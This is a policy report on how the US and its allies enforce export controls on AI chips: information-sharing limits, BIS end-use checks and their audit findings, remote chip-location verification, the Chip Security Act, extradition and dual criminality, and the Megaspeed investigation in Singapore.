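An agency that receives information from one ally often cannot pass it to another without permission. HMRC's disclosures under section 20 "may not be further disclosed without the consent of the Commissioners", the officials who run HMRC. Intelligence agencies follow a similar convention of asking the originator before telling anyone else. If Australia tells the United States about a front company in Kuala Lumpur, BIS would normally have to ask Australia before it could warn Malaysia, so the Malaysian police, who could raid the company, may be the last to learn of it.

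American agencies also face limits on sharing information with each other. The Export Control Reform Act requires federal officials to share information relevant to enforcement, but only as far as they can protect intelligence and law enforcement "sources, methods, and activities". It also keeps census and tax-return data under their own stricter rules. Prosecutors generally need a court's permission to give a foreign prosecutor material from a grand jury, the secret panel that decides whether to charge a suspect.

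Officers can use intelligence to decide which container to open, but prosecutors often cannot use it at trial. It may come from an intercepted call that no agency will acknowledge, or from an informant who would be in danger if identified. Defendants in all three countries also have a right to see material that could help them, so a prosecutor who relies on a secret source may have to choose between revealing it and dropping the charge. Courts can sometimes protect the secret, for example by accepting an unclassified summary, but the prosecutor cannot count on this when the investigation begins.

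When investigators can't use a tip in court, they usually look for other evidence of the same fact. For example, a tip that a Toronto trader is paying a factory in Shenzhen leads them to request the bank records, and the jury sees only those records. This takes longer, and it fails if the tip is the only evidence.

Promises of confidentiality do not rule out disclosure. Under the UK–US customs agreement, a country that has received information may disclose it if its constitution or laws require this in a criminal case. It must give the other country advance notice, but the notice does not give that country the right to block the disclosure. An agency therefore has to consider, before sharing a name, whether the name could be disclosed in a criminal case in the partner country.

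### When to warn a partner about a suspect

In a hypothetical case, BIS learns that a Toronto company plans to ship AI servers to China through Malaysia in ten days. Its agents want two more months to identify the person who is paying. If they tell the Canadian border agency now, it may be able to hold the servers. But holding them would alert the company, and its backers could delete their messages and start again under another name. If BIS waits, the servers will probably be in China before anyone is charged.

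The treaties give customs services some discretion over when to warn each other. The 1985 agreement requires the American and Canadian services to warn each other "on their own initiative and without delay" of activities that may lead to an offence, but only if the offence could do substantial damage to the other country's economy, public security or another vital interest. Chips for Russian missiles might meet this test, since Canada has its own sanctions. Servers for China are a weaker case if the interest at stake is mainly American. The UK–US agreement requires a similar warning only "wherever possible".

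Whether to warn immediately or protect the prosecution depends partly on how many later shipments the prosecution would prevent. Suppose an immediate warning would raise the chance of stopping the current shipment by 40 percentage points, and a successful prosecution would prevent three later shipments of the same size. If a leak would destroy the case, the warning is worth giving if the chance of a leak is below 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 13 percent. If the prosecution would prevent ten shipments, the limit falls to 4 percent. Nobody knows these figures in a real case, but investigators can often judge whether they face one large delivery or a long series of small ones.

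The case for an early warning is usually stronger with AI chips, because one shipment may be most of what a smuggler ever sends, and the servers can train models for years after they arrive. A carton of microcontrollers is a small part of Russia's supply, so letting one through to find the organiser may stop more chips in the end, unless investigators know the carton is going straight to a missile factory.

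BIS could also give the Canadian border agency the company's name and the expected date but not the source, and ask it not to contact the company. Alternatively, the two sides could let the servers travel under observation. The UK–US agreement expressly allows customs services to do this with suspect goods, and police use the same method against drug traffickers. The method is riskier with servers because the surveillance has to continue in Malaysia, and if it fails there, the allies will have helped deliver the goods.

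Withholding information from Canada also carries risks. A Canadian officer who knows nothing about the American case may inspect the shipment, question the owner and accidentally spoil the investigation. The Mounted Police may already have an informant inside the company. At the very least, BIS should ask its analyst in Ottawa to check whether a Canadian agency has an open file. The analyst can do this quietly, while a written request would pass through several offices.

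The suspicion may also be wrong. By December 2024, BIS analysts had reviewed more than 1,400 bank reports that used the key terms for export control evasion and had acted on more than 160, or about one in nine. A name from a single report is therefore a poor reason to ask another country to detain a company's goods, and an ally that acts on several bad tips will take the next one less seriously. BIS should state how confident it is and the basis for its suspicion, as far as it can without exposing the source.

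A reasonable rule is to warn the partner before the goods leave the last country where a cooperative agency can lawfully hold them. In the Toronto case, this means telling Canada within the ten days, unless BIS has good reason to trust the Malaysian authorities to act. The rule is harder to apply when the suspect's own government may have an interest in the trade, or when the company is an important local customer for the chips, as with the American inquiry into Megaspeed in Singapore. Waiting protects the case from a leak, but a government that first hears about a suspect on its territory from the newspapers may be slower to help with the warehouse and the bank records.

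## End-use checks: inspecting chips in another country

Customs declarations and bank records can show that a company in Malaysia paid for 100 AI servers and received them. To find out whether the servers are still there, someone has to visit. BIS calls these visits end-use checks and conducts two kinds. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the proposed buyer before BIS decides on a licence application, to see whether the company is real and has a plausible need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, the official visits after delivery and asks to see the goods.

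The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, although the agency processes about 30,500 licence applications a year. The other 97 percent came too late to stop the sales they examined, but they can give BIS a reason to block the buyer's next order. BIS often cannot check sales of ordinary chips any earlier, because a sale that needs no licence produces no application to check.

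### From a shipping record to a rating

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and describes how a check proceeds. An export compliance specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes a visit. After a supervisor approves it, the specialist asks the exporter for the licence, export declaration, transport documents and a description or photographs of the product. The specialist also notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the inspector arranges a date with the US embassy's help.

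The inspector is usually an export control officer, a BIS employee who works at an embassy or consulate. BIS also uses special agents and "sentinel teams", which travel abroad for a short series of checks. At the Malaysian company, the officer would ask to see the servers, compare their serial numbers with the seller's records, take photographs and ask who uses the machines.

The officer then writes a trip report and recommends a rating. A favourable rating means the buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow. An unfavourable one means the officer found signs of a violation, such as missing goods. If the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused entry or had no office at its address, the rating is "unverified". The specialist has five days to enter the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

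The auditors found problems from the first step onwards. Specialists searched millions of records largely by hand and without a common method. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, another at shipments up to five years old. None had carried out a risk assessment for their region. Of the 157 case files the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists later found documents for 79 of them, but they found nothing for seven, not even the trip report.

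A supervisor who sees only a summary cannot tell if the photographs show the wrong machines. Poor records also make the results less useful to allies. A Canadian licensing officer, for example, will want to know what the inspector saw before refusing a permit because of an unfavourable rating. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations, but the same office had already reported a lack of clear procedures in 2020.

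### Getting permission

Under international law, one state may not enforce its laws on another's territory without consent, so a BIS officer needs the host government's agreement as well as the company's. Friendly governments usually treat the visits as routine and let the embassy arrange them, and Singapore has offered to help with checks. Companies generally agree because they could lose access to American goods if they refuse. Some licences also require the buyer to admit inspectors.

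China controls end-use checks more closely. Under a 2004 understanding, BIS sends its requests to the Ministry of Commerce in Beijing, which arranges the visits and sends an official along. The ministry can delay a visit for months, which gives the company time to prepare.

In October 2022, Axelrod set deadlines for governments that prevent checks. If BIS could not complete a check within 60 days of asking, it would begin the process of putting the company on its Unverified List. If another 60 days passed without a check, it would begin moving the company to the Entity List, which is much more damaging. Because the company would suffer for its government's delay, it would have a reason to press for the check. China soon allowed more checks, and that December BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia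 was still preventing checks.

This pressure works on companies that buy American goods openly, but it does little to locate smuggled AI servers. BIS can only ask to visit an address it knows, and the last address in its records will normally be in the transit country. Access to data centres in Malaysia or Thailand therefore matters more in these cases than access to China.

### Eleven officers

BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad as of 2025, according to congress.wiki, a website that summarises American legislation. Their posts have included Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Taipei. Each officer covers a region, so the one in Singapore also has to visit companies in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia.

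These officers carried out about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal year 2025, or roughly 1,600. With 11 officers, that is nearly 150 each, or about three a week. They also have to travel, write reports, advise companies and maintain contacts with local officials. An officer working at that pace can look at a distributor's shelves and ask some questions, but reading the serial numbers of 1,000 servers could take days.

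The number of checks is growing. The officers conducted just over 1,400 in fiscal year 2024, according to the text of a House bill on congress.wiki. The bill, introduced in July 2025, would create a five-year programme with at least 20 officers abroad, but it had made no progress four months later.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but the 11 overseas officers make up about 2 percent of that total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) includes plans to "significantly increase" support for enforcement at home and overseas. The agency's annual report also mentions a large increase in enforcement staff in 2026 but does not specify how many will work abroad.

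Even a doubling would leave most exports unexamined. The auditors calculated that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year and concluded that such low coverage gives no assurance that the checks reduce the threat. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but the checks could still be useful, because a visit can deter companies that were not inspected and a well-chosen 1 percent could include many of the worst buyers. However, BIS cannot show that it chooses well if its specialists keep no record of how they select shipments.

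### When the officer cannot complete the check

Of the 676 Russia-related checks in the audit, supervisors rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Officers failed to complete a check more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation. BIS picks shipments that look risky, so these figures do not measure how common diversion is. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme runs similar checks on weapons exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* puts the unfavourable share of Blue Lantern cases in fiscal year 2025 at "less than one-third". The two programmes select and rate cases differently, so their unfavourable rates are not directly comparable.

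BIS can put a company on its public Unverified List if it was unable to confirm through a check that the company is a legitimate and reliable recipient of American goods. Exporters may then no longer sell to that company under licence exceptions, which allow some controlled goods to be exported without a licence. Before exporting goods that need no licence, the exporter must get the company's signed promise to obey the rules and cooperate with future checks. The exporter must also file an export declaration.

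These consequences matter most for ordinary chips, which the company could otherwise buy with little paperwork, and less for AI chips going to places where every sale already needs a licence. The Entity List is a stronger penalty because it requires a licence for all the goods a company's entry covers, and BIS often refuses to grant one. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS added 18 parties to the Unverified List and removed five in April 2025, then added 32 parties to the Entity List that September, some of them for evading end-use checks.

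BIS has often failed to take these steps. After an unverified check, a specialist is supposed to put the company on an internal watch list within days, so that BIS examines its licence applications more closely. The auditors found that specialists never did this in 15 of the 94 cases. One company went on the list 706 days after its check, by which time a shell company set up for a few shipments would probably have disappeared. Only eight of the 94 cases led to a listing on the public Unverified List, and specialists admitted that they should have nominated companies in another 19. One of the missed companies had ignored BIS's request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposed to be. The officer had recommended listing it, but nobody followed up, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

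However, an incomplete check does not prove diversion, because the company may have moved or its government may have refused the visit. According to the House bill to expand the officer programme, inconclusive checks can lead BIS to list people wrongly.

### Do other E5 members inspect abroad?

None of the other four members publishes figures comparable to BIS's, and none appears to have a worldwide network of officers for inspecting dual-use goods. Their licensing offices rely more on investigating the buyer before issuing a permit, and can ask an embassy to look at an address. In June 2022, Canada's border agency made a broader agreement with BIS to verify exports before and after shipment.

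The difference is partly legal. American rules still apply to a chip after export, while allied rules mostly do not, so BIS has more reason than its partners to check whether a buyer has resold it.

BIS shares its findings with Canada, but the E5 members have not publicly mentioned a common record of checks. If they lack one, Britain or Australia could approve a sale to a company that BIS was unable to verify the month before. Sharing the names of such companies would take little effort, though a partner would also need to know why the check failed to judge how suspicious the failure was.

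### What one visit can prove

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates three things that inspectors may want to verify: where a chip is, who has access to it and what they are doing with it. An end-use check is best at verifying location. If an officer reads a server's serial number in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, that server was there that day. The owner could move it the next morning, or rent it to a Chinese company without moving it.

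Matching serial numbers is also limited because the officer usually has records for one transaction, while the company may have bought other servers from a different seller. Even if the officer finds all 100 machines on one invoice, 200 on another could still be missing. Any single visit has this limit, including the June 2025 check at the Singapore-based company Megaspeed.

The chance of detecting diversion depends heavily on where the officer goes and how many machines the officer checks. For example, suppose a company has bought 1,000 servers and says it keeps 100 at each of ten sites, but it has secretly sold 20. The officer chooses three sites at random, picks ten serial numbers at random from each site's list, and asks to see those machines.

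If all 20 missing servers came from one site, the officer has a 30 percent chance of visiting it. A sample there has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing server, so the overall chance of discovery is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. If the company instead sold two servers from every site, a sample of ten has only a 19 percent chance of including a missing server at any one site. Over three sites, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.81³, or about 47 percent.

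| What the officer checks | All 20 missing from one site | Two missing from each site |
|---|---|---|
| Three sites, ten servers at each | 27% | 47% |
| Six sites, ten servers at each | 54% | 72% |
| Three sites, every server | 30% | 100% |

If the smuggler has emptied part of one site, visiting more sites helps far more than counting every machine. If the missing machines are spread across sites, a full count helps more. The officer does not know which pattern to expect, so it makes sense to sample machines at many sites and then count every machine at a few.

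These figures assume that the company does not know which sites the officer will choose. With notice, it could bring in machines from elsewhere to replace the missing ones. The replacements should have the wrong serial numbers, but a smuggler can copy a label, so reading the number electronically from the chip is safer. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. That conflicts with the need to notify the host government. As one compromise, the host could approve a visit to the company in advance, and the officer could name the site only on the day.

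Ordinary chips are much harder to verify. A factory that bought 20,000 microcontrollers may already have built them into air conditioners. The officer can check whether the factory makes air conditioners, and roughly enough of them to account for its orders, but cannot find each chip.

### Tracking chips between visits

Because a visit covers only one day, American researchers and legislators have been looking for ways to check a chip's location remotely. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and "ping-based" verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy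 or verifiability.

The table gives CSET's verdict on each method, along with some general weaknesses.

| Method | What it can show | General weakness | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | The chip was at the site that day | Slow, and the owner may have notice | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner can still get hold of the chip | The chip could come from anywhere | No |
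| Video inspection | A chip in a room | The room may not be where the owner says | No |
| Inventory software | What the operator has recorded | The operator can alter the records | No |
| GPS | The chip's coordinates | Signals are poor indoors and easy to fake | No |
| Network topology | The networks the chip connects through | The owner can redirect traffic | No |
| Ping | The chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | The chip must be online | Yes |

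In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip, which replies using a secret key that identifies it. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 4 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than about 800 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

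A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than the network allows. Interference therefore tends to make a chip look as if it could be farther away, which is a reason to investigate, although a congested network may also slow a reply. The method is less useful near a border, since a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi within 8 milliseconds could be in Vietnam or southern China.

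The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is strong evidence that pings are cheaper for routine checks, although every scenario depends on the model's assumptions about how smugglers behave.

Feldgoise also told Tavenner that pings have "serious limitations". The owner can disconnect a chip, and BIS then has to work out whether it is in China, broken or in storage. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, points out that someone with physical access may also be able to extract the key and use it to answer pings from another machine. The paper proposes identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead. Its prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

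Pings do not identify the chip's user either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location is therefore not proof of lawful use, but tracking could still help investigators find smuggled hardware by showing which chips had moved or stopped replying.

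CSET concludes that a ping system combined with a small number of physical inspections would probably work best. Pings could help BIS choose which sites to visit, the step where the auditors found it weakest. If 40 chips at a Malaysian data centre stopped replying in the same week, an officer could go there first. BIS would still need Malaysia's agreement to enter the building, and Malaysian police if the owner refused.

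American authorities have already hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a smuggling route, but someone who unpacks the servers can throw it away.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own checks

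The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method. The options include inspections, pings and written attestations by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Attestations would be the cheapest for industry but would add little to the signed certificates that smugglers can already falsify.

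The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia had not confirmed this, but it had demonstrated location software to others in 2025, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025).

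Some critics fear that tracking would expose customers to surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not detect what the chip was computing. Foreign governments may still want to know who holds the data on chips in their territory. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) asked the Commerce Department to consider testing the technology in Malaysia and, in return, working with officials there on faster customs clearance for chips that have it.

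In July 2026, legislators moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December. It would require companies to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill is not yet law, and if the final text keeps the committee's one-year deadline, the tracking requirement might not apply until the end of 2027.

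Without waiting for the bill, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits (IANS, 2026, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*). Nvidia will also send its own inspectors to customers' sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

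The company selling the chips can make access a condition of sale, which may get its inspectors into a data centre sooner than a request through an embassy would. But it would be checking customers whose orders it wants to keep, so BIS would need to verify some of the results itself.

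## Whose law was broken: joint investigations and the Megaspeed case

Suppose a BIS officer visits a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and cannot find 200 of the servers on the invoices. Anyone who sent them to China without a licence broke American law, even if no American took part. But the local police may have nothing to investigate unless someone also lied. Singapore's police faced a similar problem with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power and had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips.

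### A crime in one country and a sale in another

American export rules apply even when one Malaysian company sells a restricted chip to another, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Other governments have not always accepted that American rules apply abroad. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain ordered several companies not to comply, and a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver equipment it had withheld because of the embargo. Reagan lifted the measures that November.

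Singapore does not block American export rules. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the country does not enforce other states' unilateral controls, but it expects companies to take them into account and does not condone getting around them "through fraud or dishonest practices". A trader who resells a restricted server in Singapore may therefore have committed no local offence, but may have committed one if they lied to obtain it.

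The table shows the offences that investigators could consider after someone resells an AI server to a forbidden buyer.

| Possible offence | Whose law applies | What prosecutors must show | Where the evidence is likely to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-export without a licence | United States | The rules covered the server, and the suspect knowingly sent it without the required licence | Transit country, destination, seller's files |
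| Export without a permit | Transit country, if it controls the chip | The server was on the national list and left without a permit | Local customs records |
| False customs declaration | Country that received the declaration | The stated destination or description was untrue and, for serious charges, the declarant knew it | Customs services and carriers further along the route |
| Fraud on the seller | Usually the country where the buyer made the false statement | The buyer dishonestly misled the seller about the use or destination | The seller's contracts, emails and staff |

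Fraud is the most adaptable of these because almost every country punishes it, and sellers of AI servers routinely ask buyers to state who will use them. But it covers only some diversion. A company that honestly buys servers for itself and decides a year later to sell them to a Chinese firm may never have lied to anyone. And if the seller knew where the servers were going, prosecutors would struggle to show that the buyer had deceived it, so a fraud law can fail in the worst cases, where buyer and seller work together.

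### Dual criminality in practice

The same difficulty arises when the United States asks for help that depends on dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. The names of the offences need not match. A judge normally asks whether the conduct would have been a crime if it had happened in the judge's own country.

A Canadian court applied this test in the case of Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Canadian police arrested her in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. The alleged lie mattered because it could have led HSBC to break American sanctions. Canada no longer had equivalent sanctions, and Meng's lawyers argued that the case was really about enforcing America's.

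In May 2020, Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes ruled against Meng on this point. She found that the alleged conduct was in essence fraud, which is a crime in Canada, and that she could consider the American sanctions as part of the background explaining the bank's risk. The case ended in September 2021, when Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors before the court decided whether to commit her for extradition.

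The ruling suggests that prosecutors in an AI chip case would have a much better chance if they could show that the buyer lied to an American supplier about the end user, not just that the chips were resold without a licence. A country without a matching control will probably find no offence equivalent to unlicensed resale. Prosecutors would need evidence of the lie, and could not simply relabel an export offence as fraud.

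In the British case of Ian Norris, by contrast, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in 2008 that Britain could not extradite him to the United States for price-fixing, because price-fixing by itself had not been a crime in Britain at the time. Britain still extradited him in 2010 to face charges of obstructing the investigation. An extradition request about chips could end similarly, with the other country rejecting the export charge but approving a charge of lying. Under the usual rule of specialty, the United States could then try the suspect only for the offences the other country had approved.

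Getting evidence from another country is often easier than extraditing a suspect. The US-Canada mutual legal assistance treaty provides for help even if the conduct is not a crime in the country receiving the request. But Singapore's Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act generally requires the Attorney-General to refuse a request if the conduct would not have been an offence in Singapore. A 1931 treaty that Singapore inherited from Britain governs extradition between Singapore and the United States. Its list of extraditable crimes includes obtaining goods by false pretences but not breaking export controls.

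None of these rules prevents voluntary help. Dual criminality matters when someone refuses and officials need a court to compel them.

### When both countries ban the sale

If a Toronto trader sends microcontrollers to Russia, the sale breaks Canadian sanctions as well as American rules, so the Royal Canadian Mounted Police can seek a search warrant under Canadian law without waiting for a request from Washington. Prosecutors must then decide which country should bring the case, and their choice can affect the sentence. The maximum is 20 years in prison in the United States, ten for breaching Britain's trade sanctions and five under Canada's main sanctions statute.

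Allied help in this kind of case has led to arrests. In October 2022, Estonian officers stopped a Russian citizen, Vadim Konoshchenok, on his way into Russia with about 35 types of semiconductors and other electronic components, according to federal prosecutors in Brooklyn. Estonia is not in the E5, but it belongs to the Global Export Control Coalition and applies the EU's sanctions, so its officers could enforce their own law. They searched a warehouse he used and found ammunition. Estonia arrested him that December at the United States' request and extradited him in July 2023 on charges including conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering.

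Cyprus, another EU member, arrested Arthur Petrov, a Russian-German citizen, in August 2023 and extradited him a year later. Prosecutors in Manhattan accused him of obtaining more than $225,000 worth of microelectronics from American distributors for a company that supplied Russian weapons makers. The charges included export control violations, smuggling, wire fraud and money laundering.

The United States sent Konoshchenok to Russia in the prisoner exchange of August 2024 and Petrov in another in April 2025, before the evidence against either man was tested at trial. The allies' cooperation had worked, since it took two alleged buyers out of the trade and got them to an American court. But other agents may now hope that Moscow will bargain for them too.

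Prosecutors have had a clearer result when a suspect could be arrested in the United States. Nikolay Goltsev, a Russian-Canadian from Montreal, belonged to a network that sent more than $7 million of electronics to Russia through companies in Brooklyn. American agents arrested him in New York in 2023, so prosecutors did not need to have him extradited. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 40 months in prison.

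Matching bans help only when the countries involved belong to the coalition. If the Toronto trader ships to an accomplice in Istanbul, Canadian police can pursue the trader, but Turkish police may have no offence to investigate. The same problem usually arises with AI chips going to China.

### How Megaspeed became a large buyer

Megaspeed's rise raised questions about who controlled it. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire recounts the company's early history, drawing partly on reporting by The New York Times. Megaspeed changed owners about three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its rules to block sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Its ownership moved from a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, later Megaspeed's chief executive, to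 a newly formed company in Singapore. Four days later, in November 2023, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

At the time Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, enough for perhaps 20 high-end AI servers. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then committed to become its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because, on paper, the buyer was Singaporean.

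Public discussion of the case often conflates three possibilities. If Megaspeed physically sent restricted chips on to China without a licence, that was diversion. If its real headquarters were in China, the suppliers needed licences even for servers that never left Southeast Asia. If it kept the servers and rented computing time to Alibaba, the export rules generally did not cover this until November 2026. Counting the machines would help establish whether chips were sent on to China, but not who controlled the company.

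Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said that it ran a "legitimate and lawful business" and complied with American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that the company had also cooperated with American inspections and hired an American law firm to count its chips. A company-funded count could be useful if investigators can compare the serial numbers with the suppliers' records.

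### The American account

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department described their investigation in a joint statement in mid-November 2026. Commerce had noticed suspicious activity while monitoring possible diversion and opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month.

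That June, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials" and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Commerce and Justice departments did not disclose what the agents found or how many servers they counted, and announced no charges against Megaspeed.

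In their statement, American prosecutors cited their wider record of charging 17 defendants in six investigations of alleged semiconductor smuggling worth billions of dollars. This is good evidence that they can bring such cases. It is less useful for judging their cooperation with Singapore, because they did not describe what foreign governments contributed to the investigations.

### The Singaporean account

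Singapore's police and customs service opened an inquiry in February 2025 without a request from any foreign government. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, they were investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations about server purchases. That month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation and later told a court that the transactions were worth about $390 million. By July 2026, Singapore had charged four people and four companies with offences including this kind of fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

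The ministry describes the check at Megaspeed on 24 June 2025 as voluntary and run by BIS, and says Singapore first learned then of American interest in Megaspeed and Alice Huang. The two accounts can both be true, because American agents could have worked alongside Singaporean officers that day without having told them anything beforehand. But by then Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed for more than four months without knowing that the United States was investigating it too.

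Police interviewed Huang on the day of the check and impounded her passport so that she would remain available, since she did not live in Singapore. She was a suspect because of her position at Megaspeed.

The companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without putting them on the Singapore market. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the declarations. They could not tell from Singapore's own records, because a declaration that names Malaysia is the same whether the servers stay there or leave for China the next day. They therefore asked the United States and the destination countries for information.

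One of their requests concerned Super Micro, an American server maker from which Singapore wanted information but received only limited cooperation. On 7 July 2025, police and lawyers from the Attorney-General's Chambers asked American officials to help secure the company's cooperation, and from September the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. Singapore says it has received only "limited information or assistance in respect of the company". This complaint is about Super Micro and does not mean that the United States withheld everything it knew about Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

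A supplier's records could be very important in such an inquiry. They would normally include the buyer's statements about the end user, which a fraud prosecutor needs, and the serial numbers that would identify a server found elsewhere. The supplier's staff could also testify about whether they had believed the buyer.

In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the possibly inaccurate declarations. They did not find that the declarations were true, and they were not deciding whether anyone had broken American law. They did conclude that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, and for this gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day.

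In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro over AI servers allegedly diverted to China. Singapore may have received so little information about the company partly because the prosecutors were unwilling or unable to send evidence abroad while preparing the charges. Neither government has given this reason, however, and it would not explain why the company itself cooperated only to a limited extent.

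Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people. None of the six has been in the country since the inquiry began, so police may be unable to question them even if new evidence emerges.

### A blacklisting without a trial

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Bot Mutiny's blog post on the rule, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), lists companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS will review licence applications to supply them under a presumption of denial.

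BIS based the decision on a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, but did not state that they had diverted any. The legal test for the list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) repeated in an earlier notice, is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts. This is much easier to meet than proof beyond reasonable doubt. BIS also did not have to show that anyone had broken Singaporean law or get a foreign court's approval.

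The list therefore lets the United States act where dual criminality would be an obstacle. It cannot recover servers that have already gone or compel a witness to talk. It can harm a company that has done nothing wrong, because BIS can act on a risk. Listed companies can ask for removal, but the committee must agree unanimously to remove a name, while it needs only a majority to add one.

The day after the US listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government was looking at whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's own laws, and that it had released Alice Huang because there was "no basis for further prosecution", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported that both countries' investigations were continuing.

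### What Congress learned in December 2026

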